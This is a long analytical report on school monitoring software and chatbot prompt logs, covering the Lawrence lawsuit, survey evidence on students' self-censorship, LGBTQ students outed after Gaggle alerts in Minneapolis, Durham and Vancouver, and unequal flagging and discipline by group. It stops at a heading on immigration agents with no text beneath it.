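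According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, the district also told the court that its searches were justified, consensual or prompted by special circumstances such as emergencies. An emergency can justify opening a flagged message, but not scanning everything else. Consent is also a difficult argument if the district refused the one parent known to have withheld it.

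The district's remaining argument is that the Children's Internet Protection Act allowed the monitoring and perhaps required it, though the FCC's advice to schools is evidence against a requirement.

Even a clear ruling on Lawrence would apply only partly to chatbots. The district argues that the files were on its own platforms. A ChatGPT conversation is on OpenAI's servers, and the school has a copy only because its software made one. That weakens the ownership argument, although the school usually owns the laptop. The safety argument is also weaker for prompt capture than it was for Gaggle, because the full log isn't the part of the product that sends safety alerts. A judge who accepted a live scan for signs of suicide could still reject a searchable archive of everything the scan didn't flag.

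### What the First Amendment claim needs

To sue over the monitoring, the students must show a specific harm or the threat of one, and saying that it made them hold back isn't enough. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said that knowing the Army was collecting information about civilians' political activity discouraged them from speaking. The Lawrence students describe more than a feeling of being watched, including deleted photographs, held-back emails and administrators questioning students about their art.

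The district replies that the software only flagged and temporarily quarantined material, some of which the First Amendment might not protect. It also says students were free to write elsewhere. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports the district's argument that it also gave students Microsoft 365, which had equivalent features and no monitoring.

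That helps the district in court but weakens its safety argument. If any student can avoid the scan by using Word instead of Google Docs, students planning something they want to hide will do so, and the software will mostly read the writing of students who don't know about the alternative or have nothing to hide.

### What students say about holding back

The most quoted evidence of a chilling effect comes from CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022). Among 348 high school students who said their school monitored them, 48% agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas because they know what they do online may be monitored, and 78% said they were more careful about what they search for. The 48% figure, which most people cite as "about half," was down from 58% the year before. With a sample of 348, it could easily be five points higher or lower.

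The drop might mean students were getting used to monitoring, or it might reflect the return from remote classes, during which school laptops had been the main way to talk to friends. It could also mean that more students had moved their private conversations to their phones and no longer had candid thoughts to hold back on school accounts.

Survey questions like these are weak evidence because the statement supplies the cause ("because they know") and the student only has to agree. There is no comparison group of students whose schools don't monitor, and most teenagers hold back from adults for all sorts of reasons. Agreeing could also mean that a student has stopped typing jokes about shooting up the school, which the Florida sheriff who posts arrest videos would count as a success, or that a student has stopped looking up symptoms of depression.

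Two-thirds of the teachers surveyed agreed that students who know the school is monitoring them are less likely to visit sites that might help them, such as pages about mental health support. This question addresses the harm more directly, but the teachers were guessing what students do, so their answers are weaker evidence than the students' own.

In the same survey, 66% of students were comfortable with monitoring to find a student in a mental health crisis, and 78% with monitoring to find someone who might hurt others. Their comfort depended heavily on when the monitoring happened and who reviewed the results. While 71% were comfortable with monitoring on school devices during school hours, only 30% were if it went on all the time. For reviewing what the software found, 68% were comfortable with a school counselor and 35% with the monitoring company's staff. In Lawrence, monitoring ran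 around the clock, and Gaggle's reviewers read what the software found first.

In CDT's summer 2024 survey, published in January 2025, discomfort with monitoring was higher than a year earlier, though students and teachers described no more bad consequences than before and fewer reports to the police. General worry about student data fell from 62% of students in 2023 to 50%, so the growing unease was apparently about monitoring in particular. More people may simply have learned what the software does.

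### Reading and searching after Snowden

Better evidence would come from observing how people behave when they learn they may be watched. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could collect, and researchers used the news as a natural experiment.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which people might worry about being seen reading. Views dropped suddenly after June 2013, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, did a similar study of Google searches in 11 countries. They had people rate 282 search terms by how much trouble each might cause the searcher. Searches for terms that might get someone in trouble with the US government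 fell. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

These studies measure behavior, and reading about terrorism is lawful, so they show a chilling effect in the strict sense. They can't show who stopped reading or why. News about terrorism could have faded at the same time, and some readers may have gone to other websites. None of the readers knew that anyone had attached a name to a particular search.

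A school log could have a larger effect because it names the student and is read by a principal the student will see on Monday. On the other hand, most adults in 2013 had no easy way to avoid the NSA, while many students can avoid their school's monitoring by using a phone. Those students still ask their questions, so they lose less learning and privacy, but the school loses its chance to see a warning sign. Students whose only computer belongs to the school don't have that choice.

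### What people tell a chatbot

Chatbots may invite more disclosure than search engines, and people appear to disclose things to them despite misgivings. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated it more sensitive than the contents of email but less sensitive than a phone call. Yet many had discussed their health, finances, legal problems or mental health with ChatGPT. If students behave the same way, many will say they dislike the log but keep typing personal things. That would make the chilling effect smaller than the surveys suggest and the log more sensitive.

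Classroom records provide similar evidence. *MinorBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether chatbots handle children's prompts safely, draws on two logs from teaching chatbots, one with 282 prompts from a single science class and another with 26,525 prompts from several teachers' classes. Students asked for sexual stories, insulted the chatbot and asked how to make various crimes legal. One typed, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" The science class log held the time, the question, the answer and data about the chatbot, with no mention of names. The students may not have known that anyone would read their prompts. Even if they had all known, the logs couldn't show how many thought of a question like the one about the student's mum but didn't type it.

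Securly's counts couldn't settle whether students are more guarded with a school's own chatbot than with ChatGPT. An experiment could, by randomly assigning students different notices about who can read their prompts. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare named logs with anonymous ones in schools. The nearest is probably *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), which concerns how people feel about confiding in a chatbot depending on how lasting it makes the relationship sound. That study doesn't test whether students type different things when their school records their names.

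A large district could run the missing experiment on its own chatbot. Half the classes would see a notice that staff can read prompts by name, and the other half would see a notice that the log uses codes and that a counselor learns a name only in an emergency. Both notices would have to be true, and live alerts would stay on for everyone. Worrying prompts are rare, so a difference would be hard to detect. Securly's school chatbot drew about 0.13 flags per 100 conversations. If naming students halved that rate, the district would need about 36,000 conversations in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop. At the ten conversations per student that Securly recorded over one winter, each group would need about 3,600 students, and probably more, because one student can produce several flags. Counting all personal questions, whether or not the software flagged them, would require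 fewer students, but someone would have to read the prompts to classify them.

### Students who may want an adult to notice

Defenders of monitoring reply that a student in trouble may find it easier to type something where an adult will see it than to walk into a counselor's office. The Highline student who used Gaggle to reach school staff did this. If many students do the same, telling them that the school reads their prompts could lead the students who most need help to disclose more, even while everyone else says less.

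The evidence for this is thin. The 2022 comfort figures show that most students approve of looking for classmates in crisis, but not that they want the school to find them when they are in crisis themselves. Educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) worried less that chatbots would collect sensitive information than that they themselves would not see it. Two feared that a student would confide abuse to a chatbot instead of to an adult who could step in. This is a good reason for a school chatbot to bring in an adult when a student describes abuse, but it is little evidence of whether students would confide more or less if they knew the adult was reading.

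Schools can't settle the question of self-censorship from experience either, because staff never hear from the student who typed nothing because of the log. They can still help students who want an adult to notice. A button in the chatbot that sends the conversation to a counselor would help those who are ready to ask, and live alerts would remain for those who can only hint.

The Lawrence students allege in their complaint that the Gaggle software frequently intercepted messages seeking help, particularly about mental health, before they reached the teachers, counselors and parents the students had written to. The district says any quarantine was temporary. A trial may establish how long the messages were held and who read them in the meantime.

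## Minneapolis and the outing of LGBTQ students

The Lawrence students objected to the school reading what they wrote, but some LGBTQ students worry more about whom the school will tell. Outing means disclosing a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent, and a student who is out to friends but not to parents may have mentioned it on a school account. The evidence of outing in Minneapolis, whose schools used Gaggle from 2020 to 2022, is weaker than critics of monitoring suggest, though they often cite it. A case in Durham, North Carolina, offers stronger evidence.

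### Thirteen hundred alerts in six months

The Minneapolis district signed up with Gaggle a week after the pandemic closed its schools. The 74, a nonprofit education news site, later obtained the alerts through public records requests, and its analysis appeared in MinnPost's *What Minneapolis Public Schools learned from six months of monitoring student communications* (2021). The district's security chief, Jason Matlock, had been looking for an anonymous tip line for students to report worries about their friends. Gaggle sold one and also scanned students' Google and Microsoft accounts. The district got both, bypassing its normal purchasing rules. The first six months cost $99,603, and a three-year contract at $255,750 a year followed. In the first six months, students used the tip line three times and the scanning produced nearly 1,300 alerts.

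About 38% of the alerts concerned pornography or other sexual content, 30% suicide and self-harm, and 18% violence. Phrases such as "want to die", "Glock" and "beat her" set them off, and profanity accounted for about a fifth. Gaggle also flagged "feel depressed" in a document titled "SEL Journal", for social-emotional learning, and "suicidal" in a "mental health problems workbook". These look like assignments that asked students to write about their feelings, and students who wrote honestly were the most likely to set off an alert.

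Only about a quarter of the alerts reached the district between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on a school day. Late one night Gaggle flagged a student's suicide note, and Matlock phoned the parents, who knew their child was struggling but not how badly. The call may well have saved the student's life. But if the note had said that the student was gay and afraid of the parents, Matlock, a security chief, would have had to decide in the middle of the night how much to tell them.

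In September 2021, a 14-year-old transgender student wrote a class assignment about an earlier suicide attempt and how music had helped him cope. Gaggle flagged the assignment, which mentioned his gender identity, and his parents heard about it, according to Keierleber (2022), in *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company*. His parents support him, so the alert did not out him in any harmful way. He said he had friends who were out at school but not at home, and that the same kind of call could put them in danger.

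Other accounts go further. Privacy International's *School monitoring software places LGBTQ at risk* describes a Minneapolis student whose parents found out the student was LGBTQ when administrators contacted them about LGBTQ keywords in the student's writing. Xtra Magazine's *The Trevor Project ends partnership with surveillance software company, returns donation* says more cautiously that Gaggle's products "allegedly" led to at least one trans student in Minnesota being outed. Neither includes the student's own account, and both could be retellings of the 14-year-old's story. MinnPost's examples of trigger words in Minneapolis include none about sexual orientation or gender identity, though they are only examples. Minneapolis is therefore good evidence that an alert can lead a school to disclose a student's identity to their parents, but poor evidence that this happened to a student whose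 parents didn't already know.

The district dropped Gaggle on July 1, 2022, about a year before the contract was due to end. It told families of the decision at the bottom of a newsletter, according to YR Media's *Minneapolis Schools To End Controversial Online Surveillance Tool* (2022). Minnesota lawmakers put strict limits on digital monitoring in schools the same year, which may have contributed to the decision.

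### Why Gaggle flagged "gay" and why it stopped

Gaggle's software checked students' writing against a list of thousands of words, including "gay" and "lesbian". The company said it listed those words because LGBTQ teenagers are more likely than others to consider suicide and because the words could reveal harassment.

The first reason responds to a real problem. In a 2022 survey by the Trevor Project, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, nearly half of respondents had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 14% had attempted it. But Gaggle already looked for phrases like "want to die", so adding "gay" to its dictionary mainly flagged students who had mentioned being gay, or somebody else being gay, and had said nothing alarming. LGBTQ students are at higher risk than their classmates, but mentioning their identity does not by itself mean they are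 in danger.

The harassment argument is somewhat better, since "gay" is a common insult in many schools. But the Minneapolis student said that at his own school he had heard nearly every slur for queer and trans people, and that nobody used these two words to bully.

Contractors also read the messages that Gaggle's keywords flagged. Keierleber (2022) reported in *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, based on interviews with eight former moderators, that Gaggle used as many as 600 contractors at a time, many of them paid $10 an hour. They faced pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and one moderator worked from the bleachers at her child's basketball games. Another had expected to help stop school shootings but found himself reading the chat logs of "kids coming out to their friends". Even if no parent or principal ever heard about these chats, a stranger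 had read what a student chose to tell a friend. Gaggle said contractors saw only short snippets and no identifying details, but former contractors remembered reading long conversations and sometimes seeing students' names.

Pressure on Gaggle grew in September 2022, when The 74 reported that the company had become a corporate partner of the Trevor Project. Within hours, the nonprofit said it would return Gaggle's $25,000 donation. GoGuardian, too, had cited webinars produced with the Trevor Project, but the nonprofit told Youth Today that it did not partner with GoGuardian and had no plans to (*How the rise of school surveillance software affects LGBTQ students*, 2022).

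Gaggle removed the LGBTQ terms from its dictionary in early 2023. A Vice News documentary had shown students who felt the software targeted them, according to *AI and a company help Cajon Valley surveil students*, an article Gaggle republished on its own site. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, quotes The 74's report that the company was "citing greater acceptance of queer kids in schools". That reason is odd because Gaggle had defended the words as a way to protect students at risk of suicide, and the risk remained. Only 37% of the young people in the Trevor Project's survey called their homes affirming. Bad publicity probably explains the change at least as well.

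GoGuardian told EFF that it had also removed such terms. EFF welcomed both changes but found that monitoring tools still commonly flagged LGBTQ resources for containing words like "sex" or "breasts". Sexual health pages for gay teenagers usually contain several such words.

Deleting words from a list won't fix newer software that scans chatbot conversations, because a classifier built on a language model can recognize a conversation about coming out even if the student never types "gay". It may also treat that conversation as more worrying than a similar one about a straight crush. A vendor could check for this bias by giving the classifier pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a girl writing that she can't stop thinking about a boy in her class and a girl writing the same about another girl. If the classifier flags the prompts about same-sex crushes more often, it has the same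 fault as the old word list, but the fault is harder for outsiders to see.

### Durham's vote

Durham Public Schools tested Gaggle in 2021. Bryan and Lurye describe surveys in which most staff members said it was helpful. Then an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed an LGBTQ student to an unsupportive family.

A senior at Durham School of the Arts told the board about another case. A teacher had promised students confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and a classmate was "blindsided" when Gaggle alerted school officials to something private in it. Neither the students in the class nor the teacher knew the school was trying out the software.

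In 2023 the board voted to stop using Gaggle. It decided the product was not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

The account of the outing came from an advocate rather than the student, and one case doesn't show how often students are outed this way. The board also gave up Gaggle, which its own staff valued, and nobody can know whether the software would have brought help to a suicidal student the following year. Still, the board had a reasonable argument. A student who confides in a teacher usually gives the school a much fuller warning than Gaggle does, so software that makes students stop confiding can leave the school knowing less.

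The Durham alert was about self-harm, so taking "gay" and "lesbian" out of the dictionary would not have prevented what followed. In Vancouver, Washington, reporters who saw Gaggle's screenshots found that alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school staff. These students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with gender dysphoria (distress over a mismatch between one's sex and one's gender identity). One gay teenager had written in an online diary about living with homophobic parents. A counselor might have very good reasons to read that entry without calling the teenager's parents about it.

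### How a log can out a student

Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT on her school laptop how to tell her father she is gay. Her question could reach him in several ways, only some of which depend on the school storing her name with it.

| Route | How her father finds out | If the school keeps no names in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and call home | Software flags the conversation, and a counselor or officer phones him and explains why | Still possible, because a live alert needs a name |
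| Parent portal | He opens the monitoring company's app and sees her activity | Closed for the log, though the app may still show alerts |
| Records request | He asks the school for everything it holds about her | Mostly closed, unless somebody can match a code to her |
| Staff reading the log | An administrator looks her up over something else and mentions it to him | Closed, unless the text itself gives her away |
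| Shared screenshot | A copy travels beyond the people who needed it | Copies of the log no longer name her, but copies of alerts do |

A records request is the route a school has the least power to block once the record exists. Parents have a legal right to inspect their child's education records, so the school may have to comply. A parent portal bypasses school staff. Six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied let parents see their own child's information, so a parent could learn of a search before any counselor had considered whether telling them was safe.

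Logging prompts without names prevents outings that start from ordinary conversations nobody was worried about. Dana's question about how to come out was probably part of such a conversation, since it is not a sign of danger. GoGuardian's log would hold the question for up to six months, along with a short AI-written summary. The summary could make things worse, because Dana might have approached the subject over ten messages without ever quite saying it, and the summary might state it in one plain sentence at the top.

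But the Durham and Minneapolis cases both began with live alerts, so a masked log would have helped in neither. A rule about what the adult says on the phone would have helped. A counselor can tell a parent that their child has written about wanting to die, that the child is safe for now and that the school wants to meet tomorrow, without reading out the rest of the text. Software could make this easier by showing the caller only the sentences that raised the alarm. This doesn't work when the same sentence reveals both the danger and the secret, as it would if Dana typed that her father would throw her out if he knew. In that case the counselor needs to read everything, and perhaps the father should hear nothing until the counselor has talked to Dana.

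### How many students monitoring has outed

In the 2022 survey behind CDT's *Hidden Harms*, 29% of LGBTQ students said that they or someone they knew had been outed because of student activity monitoring, compared with 13% of all students.

Like CDT's question about contact with police, this one measures how many students have heard of a case, not how many it happened to. LGBTQ students are likely to have more LGBTQ friends, and so to hear of more cases. If about a fifth of the students surveyed were LGBTQ, the two percentages imply that around 9% of the other students knew of a case. The gap between 29% and 9% could reflect differences in how often students hear of cases as much as differences in how often they are outed.

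If a fifth of the 348 monitored high school students in that year's survey were LGBTQ, the 29% would rest on about 70 people and could easily be ten points too high or too low. Students may also be wrong about how they were outed, since they often have to guess whether a parent found out from the school, a sibling or a phone left lying around.

Students in CDT's summer 2024 survey reported no more bad consequences overall than a year earlier. The survey gives no sign that outing increased, although a total covering many kinds of harm could hide an increase.

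Screenshots among the almost 3,500 documents that the Vancouver district released show at least six students who were potentially outed to school staff. These cases are documented, but six is a minimum because reporters could count only what the documents made plain. Some of the staff may have been kind about it. The number of students whose families found out remains unknown, in Vancouver and everywhere else.

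A district could measure, with fairly little extra work, how often its calls to parents out students. Counselors already decide whether to phone home after an alert. They could record each time whether the flagged text mentioned sexual orientation or gender identity, whether the parents already knew, and whether the call revealed it. The district could publish yearly totals without names, which would give a school board like Durham's better evidence for a vote than one advocate's report.

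### What being outed does to teenagers

The main study of outing to parents supports the students' fears, with some important limits. It used the LGBTQ National Teen Survey, which researchers ran with the Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group, from April to December 2017. About 30% of the respondents, who were 13 to 17 years old and lived in the United States, said someone had outed them to their parents, according to UConn Today's *Stress of Being Outed to Parents and Caregivers* (2024).

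McCauley et al. (2024) found that the outed teenagers had more symptoms of depression and less family support as LGBTQ people than the rest. Teenagers who had found being outed more stressful also tended to report less family support, and those with less support tended to be more depressed. The strength of these links varied with gender identity.

Outing may damage a family's support for the teenager, and the loss of support may bring on depression. The study can't establish this because it surveyed everyone only once. The depression could also come first, if parents worried about a depressed child go through the child's phone and learn that the child is LGBTQ. Or parents who were already hostile may be more likely to pry, and their hostility would make outing more stressful and would make the child more depressed even if no outing occurred. Following the same teenagers for several years,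 and measuring their mood before and after their parents found out, would help to separate these explanations.

The comparison group is a problem too. LA School Report, describing what appears to be the same survey, says that 70% of respondents had not been outed and that 36% of these, about a quarter of the whole sample, had parents who didn't know. Another 45% or so of the sample had not been outed but had parents who knew, presumably in most cases because the teenager had told them. Teenagers tend to tell parents they expect to take it well, so comparing outed students with everyone who wasn't outed partly compares unsupportive families with supportive ones.

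For a counselor who has read Dana's prompt, the more useful comparison is with teenagers whose parents still don't know, and being closeted has its own harms. The study also covers outing by anyone, including friends and relatives. A call from school could be worse, because it carries official authority and may come with a suicide alert, or better, because a trained counselor can stay involved.

Outing still does not look harmless, and no plausible reading of the data suggests that teenagers benefit from it. The researchers recommend giving teenagers more control over who learns about their identity and when, which would be sensible even if the effect on depression turned out to be small. UConn Today also reports that parents who affirm their child could soften the effects of the stress, which is relevant to people who believe schools should tell parents more.

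### Whether schools should tell parents

Many parents would say that hiding something this important from them is a harm. APM Reports' *A trans teacher asked students about pronouns* (2024) describes a New Hampshire teacher who asked students for their pronouns and whether it was all right to share them with their families. The second question alarmed one mother more than the first. She felt that the school was telling children to lie and that teachers thought themselves "more trustworthy than we as parents are".

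Her position rests on more than hostility to transgender students. Parents are responsible for their child's medical care and will still be there after the teacher has moved to another job. If a teenager is depressed partly because of gender, parents who aren't told will be trying to help without knowing part of the cause. Most parents also love their children, and a policy of not telling them treats all parents as dangerous because some are.

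Opponents of routine disclosure reply that the school usually can't tell which parents are dangerous. Learning a year late is a real loss for a supportive parent, but a teenager whose parents react badly may be thrown out of their home, and the disclosure can't be undone. The teenager usually knows the parents better than the school does. On this view, the school should help the student tell them and step in without consent only when there is danger. Philadelphia's 2016 policy follows this reasoning and directs staff not to disclose a student's transgender identity to parents.

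More than 1,000 school districts, with over 10 million students, have policies saying that staff "can or should" keep a student's transgender status from parents, according to a count by Parents Defending Education cited in Alpha News, a conservative Minnesota outlet. Parents Defending Education campaigns against such policies. The count combines districts that leave the choice to staff with districts that require silence, so it overstates how many forbid telling parents. It does show that the question affects a large share of the country's students.

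The two sides disagree less about suicide than they seem to. Hardly anyone thinks a school should hide from parents that their child may be in immediate danger, unless the parents are the danger. The two sides disagree about whether the school should also tell parents the reason. A parent will ask why, and a counselor who won't answer may lose the parent's trust while the child is at risk.

Courts have recently moved toward the parents. In February 2025 the federal appeals court for New England held, in *Foote v. Town of Ludlow*, that a Massachusetts school had not violated parents' rights by using their child's chosen name and pronouns without telling them. In California, two Escondido teachers sued in 2023 over rules that barred them from telling parents about a student's gender identity without the student's consent, and parents later joined the case. In December 2025 federal judge Roger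 Benitez ruled for the teachers and parents and applied his ruling statewide. The Ninth Circuit put the ruling on hold. In March 2026, in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, the Supreme Court lifted the hold for the parents, whom it thought likely to win, and left it in place for the teachers. The order applied only during the appeal, but it makes the reasoning in *Foote* much harder to defend.

The federal government is also pressing schools to inform parents. In November 2026, according to MPR News' *LGBTQ+* page, the Department of Education was investigating the school district in neighboring St. Paul over an allegation that it conceals children's preferred gender identity from their parents.

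*Foote* and *Mirabelli* concerned students who had disclosed their gender identity at school, usually by asking teachers to use a new name. A student who asks a chatbot whether she might be transgender has told nobody at school. A court could reasonably decide that parents' rights begin when the school starts treating the child differently, in which case a stored prompt would not trigger them. But Benitez wrote more broadly of parents' right to know when a child expresses a gender identity that doesn't match their sex. A parent's lawyer could argue that typing such a prompt on a school laptop, into a log the school can read, counts as expressing one.

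If courts accepted that argument, a district with a full named log might have to work out which student questions it must disclose to parents. The log could contain many such questions, from students who were serious, curious or doing homework. A district that kept only alerts about danger would have few of these records. Schools don't need them to teach students or keep them safe, and parents can still ask their children what they have been asking, though some might object that a school shouldn't be able to avoid telling them things by choosing not to know.

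## Which students are flagged and punished more often

Critics worry that monitoring burdens some students more than others, including LGBTQ students, Black and Hispanic students, students with disabilities and students from poorer families. The burden can be unequal because of differences in how much of a student's writing the school can read, how often the software flags that writing by mistake, or what adults do with an alert.

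Small gaps in monitoring, flagging and punishment multiply. Suppose a school reads twice as much of one group's writing, its software wrongly flags that writing twice as often, and its staff are one and a half times as likely to punish a student over the same alert. The school would wrongly punish students in that group six times as often as their classmates. Most surveys measure only the end result, so they can show a gap but not its cause. The cause matters because a better classifier won't reduce the extra monitoring of students whose only computer belongs to the school.

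### Students who have only a school device

Suppose Dana's only computer is her school laptop, and she has 40 chatbot conversations a month on it. A classmate also has 40, but only 10 on a school laptop and the rest on an unmonitored computer at home. If the software wrongly flags one conversation in 200, Dana will have two false alarms in a ten-month school year, and her classmate will have one every two years. Dana gets four times as many false alarms even though the software treats their words identically.

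Civil rights groups made this argument in a 2022 letter to the Education Department, described in THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022). They said that poorer students and students of color rely more on school-issued devices, which schools are more likely to monitor around the clock. Elizabeth Laird of CDT said in EdSurge's *Student Monitoring Is Supposed to Keep Students Safe* (2022) that these students are less able to opt out of the tracking.

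Having a school laptop is no longer a sign of poverty. In CDT's 2023 survey, 85% of teachers said their school would provide devices to all students, and another 11% said it would provide them to students who needed them. Poorer and wealthier students now differ in what other devices they own.

Students who own a phone can still have private information copied to school equipment. In the same survey, 70% of students at monitored schools had charged their phone by plugging it into a school device, including 79% of Black students, 77% of Hispanic students and 69% of white students. About half of those who had done so said photos, contacts, chats or other information had started copying over.

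Some schools also monitor students' own devices, usually when a student uses the school's internet or signs in to a school account. In 2023, 46% of teachers at Title I schools, which receive federal money because they serve many low-income students, said their school did this, compared with 30% of teachers at other schools. Students in poorer schools may therefore have less privacy even on their own devices.

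It is less clear whether students with disabilities are flagged more often. CDT counts students in this group if they have an individualized education program (IEP), which sets out special instruction, or a 504 plan, which sets out accommodations. At schools that filter or block content, 55% of these students said they used workarounds to avoid monitoring or blocked pages, compared with 29% of other students. Workarounds reduce what the school can read, but GoGuardian labels getting around the filter "Concerning".

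Half the teachers in that survey agreed that students who use school devices are more likely to get in trouble for using generative AI. The survey took place three years before GoGuardian released its prompt log. Districts that use such a log to find cheating will probably widen the gap between these students and others.

### What the software misreads

A classifier can treat students differently by race or first language even without data on either. A student who types "me muero de risa" means in Spanish that something is very funny, but the literal translation is "I'm dying of laughter." English slang causes similar problems. If the people who label a classifier's training examples misread a dialect, the classifier will learn to make the same mistakes consistently.

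In a letter answering questions about this from Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Markey, Gaggle (2021) said its algorithm reviews anonymous content, so students get help regardless of race, income or sexual orientation. Its training sets averaged 45 million items, which reviewers had labeled as concerning or irrelevant without seeing names or demographic data. The company tested each new model on another 25 million items and updated its models every four to eight weeks. It trained its reviewers on bias and said that in 12 years it had received no complaints that its monitoring led to discrimination.

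Removing names prevents one kind of bias, in which a reviewer reads a sentence differently because of who wrote it, but the dialect, language and subject remain in the text. When Gaggle wrote to the senators, its software still flagged the words "gay" and "lesbian" regardless of who typed them.

Anonymity also makes bias harder to find. Gaggle argued that training reviewers was the best protection available without demographic data, but without that data it can't know whether the training works. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness, because a student who gets a false alarm can't tell how often the software flags classmates. A very large test set doesn't solve the problem either, because the same team supplied its labels, and a model that copied all the reviewers' mistakes would get a perfect score.

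Vendors could test for unequal flagging without collecting data on anyone's race. They could gather harmless prompts in several dialects and languages, have speakers of each confirm that the prompts are harmless, and count how many are flagged. A company that trains on millions of items could easily gather the roughly 1,140 prompts per dialect or language needed for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-flag rates of 2% and 4%.

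Tests of other school software give reason to test prompt monitors for bias. Laird and colleagues cite a 2023 Stanford article reporting that AI-text detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. They also cite a 2025 Chalkbeat story about a study that found racial bias in the behavior plans AI tools wrote for students. These tools do different jobs from a safety classifier, so the findings make similar bias in a prompt monitor plausible but don't show how large it is. The detector finding is also old for this technology.

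An older example is Wisconsin's system for predicting which students would drop out. Mote (2025), in *Written Answers to Questions for the Record*, told a House subcommittee about an analysis which found that the system wrongly marked Black and Latino students as unlikely to graduate on time significantly more often than white students. The system used race as an input, so removing race would be an obvious first step. Gaggle says its software does not use race, and a text classifier may have no such input to remove.

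Counting alerts by group isn't enough to prove bias. LGBTQ teenagers are more likely than others to consider suicide, so software that worked perfectly would flag a larger share of them. The fairer comparison is how often the software flags students in each group who are not in danger, which requires someone to find out what happened after each alert.

### Twenty false alarms or forty

Suppose two hypothetical groups of 1,000 students each include 10 who are in danger, and the software finds 8 of the 10 in each group. Each year it also wrongly flags about 2% of Group A and about 4% of Group B, perhaps because Group B writes in a dialect the software often misinterprets.

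| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students in danger whom the software finds | 8 | 8 |
| Students wrongly flagged in one year | 20 | 40 |
| Share of flagged students who are in danger | 29% | 17% |
| Students with at least one false alarm after four years | 78 | 151 |
| Students with two or more false alarms after four years | 2 | 9 |

Group B gets twice as many false alarms as Group A and no more protection. If five out of six alerts about Group B are false, a tired counselor may also start to skim them and miss one of the eight that are real.

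The last two rows assume that the school keeps every false alarm and that each student's chance of one stays the same from year to year. The gap between the groups is twofold for a single false alarm but about fourfold for two or more. Several entries in a record look like a pattern, and a reviewer or principal may not know that each was a mistake. Gaggle's reviewers check for earlier flagged items from the same student, so an old false alarm could make them more likely to send an alert about an ambiguous new sentence. In a real school, false alarms would probably be concentrated among fewer students than in these rows, because a student whose dialect the software misreads in ninth grade will still use that dialect in twelfth.

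Gaggle's retention rules would allow such a record to build up. The company told the senators that it deletes data that doesn't indicate a threat after 30 days. It keeps incident data until the student leaves the district, the district asks for a full purge or the contract ends. An alert that the school later dismisses could therefore stay on file for years.

If the school deleted each dismissed alert after 30 days, it would hold about two false alarms from Group A and three from Group B at any time. The software would be just as biased, but a principal looking up a student in April would rarely find an old false alarm.

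### What adults do with an alert

A good test of whether staff respond differently to different students would give them identical transcripts under different names and compare their decisions. The survey evidence is less direct, and some of the gaps it shows between groups could come from differences in how much students are monitored or how their messages are classified.

In CDT's 2022 survey, 31% of LGBTQ students said that police had contacted them or someone they knew because of monitoring, compared with 19% of other students. Cyberlaw Clinic (2022), a Harvard program that filed a comment with the Education Department on CDT's behalf, reports these figures.

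Like the outing figures from the same survey, this gap in reported police contact is probably based on answers from a small number of LGBTQ students, who may also hear of more cases than other students do. Some of the police contact may have followed real signs of suicide risk. In CDT's 2023 survey, 26% of students at monitored schools reported police contact for themselves or another student. CDT noted a difference between older and younger students on this question but none between LGBTQ students and others.

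The 2023 survey did find gaps in discipline. Half of LGBTQ students said they or another student had got in trouble for something monitoring caught them doing online, compared with 39% of other students. Among LGBTQ students, 39% said someone had got in trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them, compared with 31% of others. The question about reactions comes closer to measuring how adults respond, because the trouble began in the conversation with the adult and not in what the student typed.

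Reactions may matter especially for students with disabilities, some of whom find sudden questioning by an adult hard to handle. At monitored schools, 44% of licensed special education teachers knew of a student who had got in trouble for a reaction, compared with 32% of other teachers. They were also more likely to know of police contact (46% to 30%), but less likely to say a student had got in trouble for something done online (48% to 55%). That last result makes it too simple to say, as CDT's summary does, that students with disabilities face higher rates of discipline from monitoring.

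Special education teachers' reports are also an imperfect measure of how their students are treated. In that survey, 81% of these teachers had received required training on monitoring, compared with 59% of other teachers, so they may hear more about what happens after an alert. The same caution applies to teachers at Title I schools, who were more likely to have had the training and to know of police contact (42%, compared with 34% at other schools).

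Where the alerts go is more revealing, because schools decide this before any student types anything. When asked who receives alerts after school hours, 46% of Title I teachers named someone in public safety, a category that included police and immigration officers, compared with 24% of teachers at other schools. If those answers are right, a student at a poorer school is more likely to get a visit from an officer for typing the same sentence at 10 p.m., even if every adult involved is fair.

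Schools also respond to alerts within disciplinary systems that already treat groups differently. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Limit Fixes for Systemic Racism in Schools* (2026) describes a 2018 agreement between the Education Department and the Durham district, reached after the department found that the district suspended Black students disproportionately. Durham later tested Gaggle and dropped it. A district with that history can't assume that alerts will lead to equal punishments just because software produced them.

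LGBTQ students are also less likely to trust how schools respond to alerts. In 2023, 36% of LGBTQ students at monitored schools agreed that their school handled alerts fairly and consistently, compared with 55% of other students and 68% of teachers. The gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, but students who expect it have more reason to hide what they are going through.

### Contact by immigration agents

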